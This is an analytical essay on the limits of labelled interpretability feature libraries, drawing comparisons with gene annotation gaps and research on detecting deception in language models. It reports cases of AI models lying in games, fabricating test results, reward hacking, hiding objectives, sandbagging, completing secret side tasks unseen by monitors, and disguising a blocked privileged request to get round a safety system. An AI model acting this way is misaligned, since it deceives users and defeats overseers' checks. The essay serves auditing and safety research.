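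Some genes of unknown function are clearly important. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* (Kondratyeva, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2022) describes an artificial bacterium whose makers cut its genome to a minimal set of 473 genes. Its makers could not give a specific function for 149 of those genes, or even a broad category for 79 of the 149. A gene kept in a minimal genome probably does something the cell needs.

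Cancer research shows which genes tend to be neglected. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, started with 6,744 genes whose activity was associated with worse survival in almost 8,000 patients. They called a gene "functionally enigmatic" if it had no more than 50 papers, which applied to about two-thirds of them. These genes had far fewer useful annotations:

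| Share of genes without a classification | Poorly studied | Well studied |
|---|---|---|
| Any biological process term | 10.8% | under 1% |
| A reduced set of more informative terms | 53% | 32% |
| A place in a known pathway | 93% | 68% |

The first row makes the coverage look better than it is, because many of the poorly studied genes had only broad terms such as "cellular metabolic process".

A gene can be associated with survival without driving cancer, and Maertens and colleagues expected many of the associations to be incidental. They therefore repeated the analysis on genes that also varied strongly between tumours and belonged to networks of genes with related activity. About 70% of these genes were also poorly studied.

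The neglected genes differed systematically from the well-studied ones. They were more likely to exist only in primates, and experiments on flies or yeast could not have revealed what those genes do. About 10% were linked to a disease with a simple pattern of inheritance, compared with almost 30% of the well-studied genes. Researchers discovered many genes because a single mutation caused an obvious illness, and genes that each add a little to a common disease are harder to notice.

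The gaps also clustered by subject. In prostate cancer, 80% of the genes in one group involved in processing RNA were poorly studied, compared with 34% in a group involved in cell division. In a type of brain tumour, Maertens and colleagues found a group of 60 genes with related activity but no significant record of interactions between their proteins. Patterns of gene activity in other datasets suggested that 24 of the 60 help to insulate nerve fibres in the brain, a process for which only 33 human genes had annotations at the time. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason not to dismiss such a group as noise or treat missing records as negative findings.

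### How gaps hide a real finding

Even gaps that fall at random can hide a real result. Take the earlier list of 100 genes, eight of which carried the term "DNA repair" where chance predicted one. Now delete half of the term's annotations. If the list loses its share, four of its genes still carry the term where 0.5 would be expected, so the term is still eight times as common as chance predicts. But small counts are weaker evidence:

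| Annotations | Expected | Found | Chance probability | Corrected for 1,000 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 8 | 0.000007 | 0.007 |
| Half missing at random | 0.5 | 4 | 0.002 | above 1 |
| Half missing, including six of the eight on this list | 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | above 1 |

A corrected result above 1 means no evidence is left. The biology is the same in all three rows. The last row is the realistic worry for anyone studying a neglected subject, because the genes on such a list are the most likely to lack annotations.

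The same would happen with features in an AI model. If a company retrained a model and most of the features that changed were of a kind labellers had skipped, the enrichment test would show nothing unusual.

### The dispute over human and mouse genes

Missing labels can also produce a false finding, and biologists argued for several years about a likely case. Humans and mice both inherited the gene *MAP4K2* from a common ancestor. Matching genes in different species are called orthologs. Genes that arose when an ancestor's gene was copied within the genome, such as human *MAP4K2* and human *MAP4K3*, are called paralogs. Biologists usually assume that orthologs have more similar functions than paralogs do, which is one reason they copy annotations from mice to humans.

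Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, tested this assumption with experimental annotations for more than 8,900 genes. They scored each pair of genes by how many of their annotation terms matched. Human and mouse orthologs averaged 0.4 to 0.5 for biological process, whether their proteins were nearly identical or only half identical. Paralogs with very similar proteins scored higher. The human and mouse versions of MAP4K2 are 94% identical as proteins but scored only 5% for functional similarity, while the two human paralogs scored 82%. Nehrt and colleagues concluded that the cell a protein works in matters more than its sequence.

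Thomas, Wood and colleagues, including Judith Blake, one of the Gene Ontology's founders, replied in *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity* (2012). They argued that the score measured agreement between records, not between functions. The human *MAP4K2* record came from experiments on a chain of signals inside cells. The mouse record came from mutant mice and concerned the movement of vesicles, small packages that carry material around a cell. Apparently nobody had tested the mouse gene for signalling. Research on fruit flies had already linked the two processes, so the records could well describe different parts of the same job.

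Thomas and colleagues then compared all the experimental annotations for the two species. Mouse genes had 22,114 annotations for developmental processes, while human genes had 3,197. Human genes had more annotations for "protein binding", with 12,318 compared to 6,151 for mouse genes. Researchers can breed mutant mice and watch them develop, but they mostly study human genes in isolated cells. Two mouse genes will therefore tend to have more similar annotations than a mouse gene and its human counterpart.

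Nehrt and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They had repeated their analysis using only functions studied in both species, then only annotations from separate papers, then only matching types of evidence. Each time, paralogs were still more similar in function than orthologs. Thomas and colleagues' explanation was plausible, but they had not shown that correcting for it would reverse the result.

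*Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* (Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues, 2012) found that annotations from different papers agree more when the papers share an author, and that paralogs within a species are much more likely than orthologs to have been studied by the same people. After excluding papers with shared authors and correcting for how similar two random genes from the same pair of species look, the study found that orthologs were slightly more similar than paralogs across 13 species.

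Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, doubted that annotations could settle the question. They looked at 31 pairs of human and mouse genes that had identical proteins and had been studied together in the same paper. Eight of the pairs had no annotation from those papers in common. The measured similarity of orthologs for biological process also rose by 14.8% a year between 2006 and 2011, compared with 5.6% and 1.4% for two kinds of paralogs. Chen and Zhang instead used direct measurements of gene activity, which supported the usual assumption. Later work, such as *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs*, also supports it.

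The usual assumption therefore seems to hold, though more weakly than most biologists had thought, and much of the original result probably reflected who had studied what. A concept library could easily create the same false impression. If one team labels a chat model using conversations and another labels a coding model using software, the models will appear to have little in common in the records, regardless of what is inside them.

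### Four reasons a feature may seem to be missing

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's lending model keeps track of applicants' religion. The auditor searches a library of the model's labelled features for "religion" and finds nothing. If the model does track religion, there are four possible explanations:

1. **Never captured.** The model represents religion, but the SAE has no feature for it.
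2. **Not labelled.** The SAE has the feature, but nobody has given it a label.
3. **Wrongly labelled.** The label is "place names", because the strongest examples mention Mecca and Canterbury.
4. **No word for it.** The model sorts applicants by a mixture of surname, district and diet that overlaps with religion but matches no human category.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

The usual measure of an SAE is the share of the variation in a model's activations that it reproduces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how misleading this measure can be. Many language models have a few enormous activations, which vary mostly along a single direction. If 99% of all the variation lies along that direction, an SAE that reproduces that 99% perfectly but misses a third of the rest will still score 99.67%.

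Something close to this happened with Qwen2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's SAEs reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Across the models they measured, the SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of this variation. The distortion is much smaller in some SAEs released by other groups, including sets for Gemma 2, Llama and GPT-2, partly because of how those groups prepared the activations.

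Even without this distortion, a high score can vary a lot within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the unexplained share in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22.

Bigger dictionaries help, but perhaps only up to a point. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give a formula that other researchers fitted to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

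unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

With d as the number of features, the formula gives 31% for 16,384 features, 22% for a million, and 18.6% for a dictionary of unlimited size. Shi and colleagues caution that the last figure is an extrapolation and not a proven limit. The same research found that large SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as small ones, so the omissions, like the neglected cancer genes, are not random.

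Researchers call what an SAE leaves out its "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues point out that they use the term for quantities that cannot be compared:

| What is measured | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | up to 35% |
| Influence passing through unexplained parts of a circuit | an 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about three-quarters |

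The last figure is the researchers' judgement of their results. None of the three figures is the probability that a particular concept is missing, because a small part of the activations can matter a lot. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers isolated a part of each concept's direction that was closely tied to the words the model might produce. This part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variation. When they swapped it for the same part of another concept's direction, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainder instead, the second concept appeared there in 5% of trials.

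Some concepts are also a poor fit for an SAE of any size, such as those spread thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which reasoning has one stable component and many small, varying ones. For instance, the stable component might have a strength of 3 and 100 others about 0.3 each, which makes the small ones together as strong as the large one. An SAE that ignores anything below 1 would keep the stable component and lose nearly all the rest. It could then show that the language model was reasoning, but not what distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

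Other concepts have curved representations. Some models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and an SAE tends to cover such a shape with many local features. Shi and colleagues cite work on Llama 3.1 8B in which most of the SAEs tested represented years with some features for decades and others for final digits. A labeller might correctly label one feature "1980s" and another "years ending in 7", but never find a feature that means "year".

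### Features with no label or the wrong one

An SAE may capture a concept in a feature that nobody has labelled. Safe-SAIL labelled 1,758 of about 102,000 features, or fewer than 2%. Delisle and Tan found that labelling the most important features first can waste limited labelling effort. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five models, an average of 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. The top features were mostly arbitrary pieces of the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan excluded features aligned with that direction, 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match.

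A wrong label is worse than a blank in one respect, because it hides the gap. *Functional unknomics* describes a fruit fly gene annotated as a protein-cutting enzyme because it distantly resembles a family of such enzymes. The gene's protein lacks amino acids that the family shares, so the annotation is doubtful, but it still takes the gene off any list of unknowns. The paper warns that genes accumulate annotations over time and that few wrong ones get corrected.

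People also find patterns very easily. Shi and colleagues recount a study of BERT, an older language model, in which annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. They saw a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions, which nobody expects to mean anything, and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. One neuron received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. So if the auditor's religion feature has a label, the label's apparent fit with its examples is weak evidence that it is the right one.

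### Concepts without a word

Three Google DeepMind researchers, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), address the fourth gap in their position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. Their best evidence is that a team including Kim had earlier extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts.

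Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words would reduce wishful thinking. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Readers may assume from the familiar word that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment, and an invented word would remind them to check. Biologists named tumour necrosis factor too early, after seeing it kill tumours, and Ryan and colleagues say the name still distracts from its many other roles, such as in inflammation.

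The paper answers four objections:

- **Machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve.** Hewitt and colleagues expect the reverse once models surpass people, because people cannot yet describe what they cannot do.
- **Existing words are enough, if the description is long enough.** They accept that a long description may often be possible, but compare it to discussing houses without the word "house". It would be tedious, and nobody could form words like "houseboat".
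- **A complete map of a model's circuits would explain everything.** They doubt that such maps can keep up with larger models, and note that biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system without fully understanding the worm.
- **Researchers should aim for exact mechanisms, without abstraction.** They reply that there is no obvious level at which to stop, since nobody wants an account of every atom in the chip.

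The second objection is the most relevant to a library, where it is stronger than in conversation. An ontology term consists of an identifier, a short name and a definition of any length, so it can cover a concept that takes a paragraph to describe without much trouble, but it is hard to write a term for a concept that nobody can yet describe.

The paper's experiments don't cover that case. Hewitt and colleagues added invented words to the vocabulary of a Gemma model and trained only the numbers that represent each word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words conveyed human ideas to the model: one made it write longer answers when asked, and the other made its answers more varied. A third word was meant to capture what the model itself considered a good answer. When they used this word to ask for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, the model wrote an effusive one, and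 when they asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused to help. This shows something about the model's preferences, but ordinary English can describe it well. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so somebody must already suspect that there is something to name.

Sticking to existing words is also risky. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn that researchers can impose human categories on a model and then mistake them for discoveries. They point to studies in which people grouped features by hand under headings such as "capital" before the model's workings made sense. Similarly, *Missing Links Between Gene Function and Physiology in Genomics* notes that biologists look for the functions a cell needs according to current ideas, and so could overlook one that nobody has thought of.

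### What silence proves

How much should the auditor's empty search count? Suppose the auditor began by thinking there was a 10% chance that the lending model tracks religion. If it does, the search succeeds only if the SAE captured the concept (60%), somebody labelled the feature (50%) and the label was right (70%):

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

The first figure is about the share of London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The other two are guesses. Suppose also that if the model does not track religion, there is a 2% chance that the search turns up a misleading match. The probability that the model tracks religion after an empty search is then:

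(0.10 × 0.79) / (0.10 × 0.79 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.08

The search has lowered the probability from 10% to 8%, which is hardly worth reporting. A library that found 95% of such concepts would be very different:

| | Library finds 21% | Library finds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10% | 10% |
| After finding nothing | 8% | 0.6% |
| After finding a match | 54% | 84% |

A match is useful even when it comes from the poor library, because it raises the probability more than fivefold, but the lack of a match in that library is unreliable evidence.

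Fixing only one weakness would not change this result much. Labelling every feature would double the detection rate to 42%, but an empty search would still leave a probability of about 6% that the concept is present. For the detection rate to reach 95%, each of the three steps would have to succeed more than 98% of the time. The calculation also leaves out concepts that have no word, since the auditor would not know what to search for.

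Ten empty searches with different SAEs may be little more informative than one, because SAEs of different sizes tend to fail on the same passages and labelling models miss many of the same concepts. If the searches were independent, each with a 21% chance of success, ten empty ones would bring the probability down to about 1%.

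## What a library would miss about deception, goals and plans

An auditor who searches a library for "deception" will probably find a feature with that label, because people write a great deal about lying and SAEs learn features for common subjects. But even a correctly labelled feature may not activate when the model itself deceives someone.

### Text about lying and models that lie

A text can be about lying or not, and the model that produces it can be lying or not:

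| | Text about lying | Text about something else |
|---|---|---|
| The model is honest | An accurate summary of a fraud trial | A bread recipe |
| The model is lying | A false claim that a rival is a liar | "All the tests passed", when it ran none |

A feature for the topic of lying fires on the fraud trial and the false accusation, whereas a feature for the state of lying would fire on the false accusation and the false test report.

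Automatic labelling has trouble telling a feature for the topic of deception from one that is active when the model itself deceives, because the labelling model usually reads excerpts that people wrote. The language model was only reading those excerpts, not lying. A topic feature that fires on fraud trials therefore gets the label "deception", and more excerpts of the same kind confirm it, without anyone checking what the feature does when the model tells a lie.

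Suppose a company uses a topic feature as an alarm for lies on 1,000 replies. Ten of the replies are lies, and one of those mentions dishonesty. Another 50 are honest answers to questions about scams. The alarm goes off 51 times and catches one of the ten lies.

Conversely, a feature that responds to false statements by the speaker might fire, in novels, on dialogue the narrator has already contradicted. Its label could then be "dialogue in fiction", and a search for "deception" would miss it.

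### Lies in a game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines what labelled features do while a model lies. It adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The prompt gives the model an invented transcript of the first rounds and assigns it the role of Fascist Leader. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. A rule forbids lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it, so lying is the easiest way to win.

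All 38 models tested lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the results are weak evidence of how often each model lies.

In a Gemma 2 model, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one expected feature, "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably, and it may have been responding to the topic, since the game is about secret roles.

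The researchers also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE. They searched for features with labels related to deception and turned them down as far as the software allowed, then turned them up. The model kept lying about its faction. Turning down a banana feature with the same software could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering worked for at least some topics.

This is good evidence against using those particular labels as lie detectors, but weaker evidence that the models had no feature for deception. The model was prompted to play "ruthlessly to win", and bluffing is part of the game. A feature for betrayal might correctly stay inactive during a bluff at poker. Several features could also jointly produce a lie, in which case turning one down would change little.

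A better test would run the same game twice and change only the model's secret role, so that "I am a Liberal" would be true in one run and false in the other. A feature that differed between the runs might still represent the role rather than the lie, so the test would also need runs in which a Fascist Leader tells the truth.

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast these failures with a second experiment, in which they set the labels aside. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade shares on inside information, and sorted the replies by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither. For each SAE feature, they then compared the average activation in the trading group with that in the refusing group:

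difference = | average when trading − average when refusing |

The two groups separated in plots of the features for both an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that unlabelled activity, taken together, carries a signal that individual labels don't capture.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The groups differ in whether the model traded, not whether it lied. In the smaller model, which did have labels, the features that best separated the groups concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features could reflect the wording of a trade order as easily as an intention to break the rules. Each SAE also had about 65,000 features, so around 65 would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance, and the researchers don't report testing the pattern on new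 prompts. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they can't show that removing the labels caused the difference in results.

### Categories for harmful content

Many vocabularies for AI safety come from content moderation, which decides what text a company should block. Safe-SAIL's four domains, which include pornography and terror, are an example. They name subjects that can make a text harmful, but a model can deceive someone about any subject.

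Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on testing published with the model, describes a session in which the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it could not run code in that session. A content filter would not flag this message, because a browser game is a harmless topic.

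Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences to look for cases where the model's internal state differed from what it said or did. The card lists ten patterns, including these:

| Pattern | Inside the model | In its words or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed caveat | It treats a caveat as important | It leaves the caveat out |
| Awareness of fabrication | It represents a result as invented | It presents the result as real |
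| Imagined approval | It represents the user as having agreed | It takes a consequential step nobody asked for |
| Early decision | It has already chosen a harmful action | It reasons at length about whether to act |

Each pattern is a mismatch between the two columns. The library could label a unit with a term such as "invented result", but the unit might also fire when the model openly writes fiction. An auditor has to compare the unit's activity with the model's output to the user before calling something deception.

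An ontology would also have to define deception, and existing definitions differ. According to DeLeeuw and colleagues, one research group defines it as the systematic production of false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, while another group requires that the speaker intentionally communicate something it doesn't believe. Their own definition is based on behaviour and includes fabricated information.

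Suppose a model invents a court case for a legal brief, and nothing in its activations distinguishes the invented case from real ones. The model has deceived the reader under the behavioural definition, but has made a mistake under the definition that requires intent. Separate terms for "false statement" and "statement represented as false" would avoid this dispute. A lawyer could establish the first from the brief alone, while the second requires evidence from the model's internals.

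### Plans as connections between units

A plan links something the model is doing now to something it will do later, and a list of active labels leaves out that link. Suppose a software agent deletes a log file twice, and the features labelled "disk nearly full", "auditor" and "delete the log" fire at the same strengths both times. Someone reading only the labels could not tell that the agent was making room on the disk the first time and hiding something from the auditor the second.

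Attribution graphs are a way to recover the difference. Anthropic researchers developed them in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace parts of the model with a dictionary of features that approximates the same computation, and hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. For a given prompt, each earlier feature then adds a definite amount to a later one:

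contribution = strength of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The connection depends on the prompt, because attention does. In the example, the sums might be:

| Contribution to "delete the log" | Making room | Hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| From "disk nearly full" | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| From "auditor" | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), used these graphs to find a real but harmless plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit" instead. The label "rabbit" identified the word but not its role as the planned ending. The researchers inferred that role from the graph and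 confirmed it by suppressing the features.

These graphs resemble the Gene Ontology's causal activity models, which link one gene product's activity to the next. But a causal activity model describes a pathway that cells use repeatedly, while an attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can't show why the AI model attended to the auditor.

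A goal is harder to record than a plan for one line of verse. A model that seeks approval might flatter one user, hide a mistake from another and pad an essay for a third. The graphs for these three behaviours could share few features, and the evidence for a goal would be that all three serve the same end. An annotation for approval-seeking would therefore have to refer to experiments on different tasks, and might not refer to any single unit.

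Timing can be part of the evidence too. In Anthropic's "early decision" pattern, the model represents its choice before the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it. The same features might appear in a model that reasoned first and decided afterwards. An annotation that gave only the features and their average strengths would not show whether the choice or the reasoning came first.

### States that are rare in text

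The states that most worry safety researchers hardly occur in the text that labelling models read. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. Safe-SAIL wrote its labels from 200,000 queries. At the rate Anthropic found, even that many Mythos 5.1 completions would contain fewer than 20 such cases, and most human writing contains nothing like them.

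A feature that responds to a model's deception, goals or plans will get its label from ordinary text, so a feature for evading permission checks could be labelled "server configuration".

The names for these states are also new and still changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. "Oversight gaming" is a subtype in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI clarified this relationship on 9 September, six days after it published the card. The terms have definitions and a subtype relation, so they could go into an ontology. But OpenAI measures metagaming only in the reasoning that the model writes out, so someone would still have to find out which units inside the model, if any, correspond to these terms.

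Researchers can get round the scarcity by collecting examples of the behaviour itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Goodfire built probes to detect the signal. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which combination of activations separates two sets of examples:

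score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x is an activation, each w is a weight learned from the examples, and b is an offset. People label the episodes as hacking or honest and don't need to label any units.

A probe can confuse topic with state, just as a label can. If all the hacking examples come from programming and all the honest ones from essay writing, a probe could score perfectly by detecting computer code. The hacking and honest examples therefore need to cover the same kinds of task. A probe also offers little help with a state that nobody has thought to look for.

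### An audit of a hidden objective

Auditors have nevertheless found goals that they didn't know to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They taught the model about many such flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. Further training made it conceal this aim.

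Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its secret objective, and three found it. Those three used SAEs, analysis of the training data, and attempts to get the model to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data, so we can't tell from its failure which kind of access mattered more.

The SAE was useful mainly for finding relevant training documents. An auditor could take an unlabelled feature that was active while the model behaved oddly and look up the documents that activated it most strongly. Those documents described the flaws in plain English, so the auditor could understand them without a label for the feature. A library would probably not have contained a term for "does whatever reward models overrate".

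Real training data may contain no such confession, but a later result suggests that auditors can sometimes succeed without one. Fraser-Taliente and co-workers at Anthropic had automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model using a tool that translates activations into sentences. Auditors with the tool did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without the model's training data.

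### Persona features and emotions

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is an even clearer case of activity coming before labels. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigated why, in three steps:

1. Compare feature activations before and after the harmful training, and list the features that changed most.
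2. Strengthen or weaken those features to find out which ones affect misbehaviour.
3. Read the text that activates them, and write labels.

The most important feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", fired on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Someone who had read only the quotations might have labelled it "fictional villains" and investigated no further. The researchers found the feature through the comparison and established its effect through the intervention, while the label made the result easier to understand.

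A direction taken from a model that already misbehaves could be a by-product of the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a persona subspace before anyone has made a misaligned model. It compares interventions on this subspace with those on random subspaces of the same size, and includes a test to separate persona from writing style, because earlier work had found the two entangled in activations. It also cites evidence that models misaligned in separate training runs develop nearly the same direction in their activations. A library could sensibly attach a term to such a subspace and cite the interventions as evidence.

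Anthropic's 2026 study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in the reverse order, from words to units. The researchers started with a list of emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and derived a direction in the activations for each word. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, and strengthening the "calm" direction made it less likely to do either.

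This result weakens the case against topic labels. The researchers used the words to choose which directions to extract from stories about other characters, but they needed interventions to show that these directions, such as the one for desperation, also influence the model's own conduct. A direction for lying in fiction might do the same, and an annotation should record whether anyone has tested this.

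### Recognising a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so safety researchers want to detect this recognition even when the model doesn't mention it. In 2025, Anthropic weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations associated with being tested, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. This suggested that part of the model's good conduct depended on recognising the test, which a label alone could not have shown. Anthropic also inhibited such representations when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

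The translation tool gives another kind of evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation vector into a description, and the other learns to turn the description back into a vector:

activation vector x → description → reconstructed vector x̂

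Training rewards the pair for making x̂ close to x. The description can be any text, so it can express combinations that no list of terms includes. The researchers used the tool to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test but never said so, and they checked these findings with other methods.

If an activation vector represents that the user is a nurse, the descriptions "the user is a nurse" and "the user is a nurse who dislikes the job" may lead to equally good reconstructions. The reward then does not favour the accurate one. The researchers note that nothing in the training directly rewards faithful or readable descriptions, though by their measures the descriptions became more informative during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a further objection in its title, that a description may identify what an activation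 represents without explaining what the model does with it.

Pafla and colleagues illustrate a similar gap with a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. One system adds up points, including one point for a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A nurse can change that entry and see how the score changes. The other is a chatbot that gives plausible reasons but answers "it depends" when a doctor asks what would reverse its advice. Like the chatbot's reasons, a fluent description of an activation is unconfirmed until someone changes the activation and the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

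### Model internals in system cards

Companies have more reason to examine models' internals as written reasoning becomes less reliable evidence of what a model is doing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could also underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, when instructed to complete a harmful side task in secret, did so undetected about 25% of the time when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and still 16% to 17% of the time when the monitor could.

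Anthropic used labelled features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the model's card. Software periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded the activations of features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking, recognising a test and distress. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%, grouped them, and filtered the groups for worrying behaviour.

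Here the labels decided where people looked, and some of the results were useful. But a cut-off at the top 1% flags the same share of transcripts however common the behaviour is. Suppose 3,000 of a company's 100,000 transcripts contain deception. The top 1% for one deception feature is 1,000 transcripts, so the software would miss at least 2,000 of the deceptive ones. If no transcripts contained deception, it would still flag 1,000.

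Labelled features also helped to interpret misbehaviour that Anthropic already knew about. A safety system once blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request to try to get round it. *claude mythos preview system card*, a forum post that quotes the card, reports that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model knew its actions were deceptive, even where that was unclear from its words.

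This is the best evidence against a general claim that deception labels fail when models deceive. But it doesn't fully separate topic from state, because the model was reasoning about how to avoid a block, and features for the topic of concealment might fire on that reasoning. Comparing these episodes with ones in which the model discussed the same block and then obeyed it would help to tell the two apart. In June 2026, Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about Mythos 5, reporting that the model's internals indicated awareness that its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive.

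By September, the analysis of internals in the Mythos 5.1 card relied on free-text descriptions. An AI investigator read transcripts using the translation tool and looked for differences between the model's internal representations and its output. Another step grouped the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed. At the point where the model wrote that it had tested its browser game, the tool produced the description "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript already showed that the claim was false, and the translated activity added evidence that the model represented it as false.

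In another example, the model had a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, and nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". The conversation was artificial, and the model may have detected this from its style. But the tool might also describe many ordinary conversations this way. Running it on similar conversations with real users would show how often it does.

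Anthropic considered none of the ten patterns a sign of significant misalignment. The analysis mostly covered transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. It was therefore much better suited to explaining suspicious behaviour than to finding a hidden state in a model that had behaved normally. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, again has a section on the model's internals.

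## Ways to build a library and limit its faults

Before people can record states like these in a library, they have to decide where the terms come from, who approves them and what evidence an annotation needs. Neuroscientists have already faced these decisions in trying to match activity in parts of the brain to mental processes. Labelling deception or goals is more like their problem than like gene annotation, because psychologists have no agreed list of the mind's parts.

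### Reading a mental state from brain activity

In a typical brain-imaging experiment, people perform a task while a scanner records which regions become more active. Researchers can then infer that a memory task, for example, is enough to activate a region. Inferring from activity in that region that someone is using memory is called reverse inference. It often fails because other tasks may activate the same region. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a pattern of activity seen in people who report anxiety. Researchers can infer from this pattern that someone is anxious only if the pattern is specific to anxiety.

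Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, use Bayes' rule to work out how much a reverse inference is worth:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose 10% of experiments involve working memory, and two regions respond as follows:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Active in working-memory experiments | 80% | 30% |
| Active in all experiments | 60% | 5% |
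| Probability of working memory, given activity | 13% | 60% |

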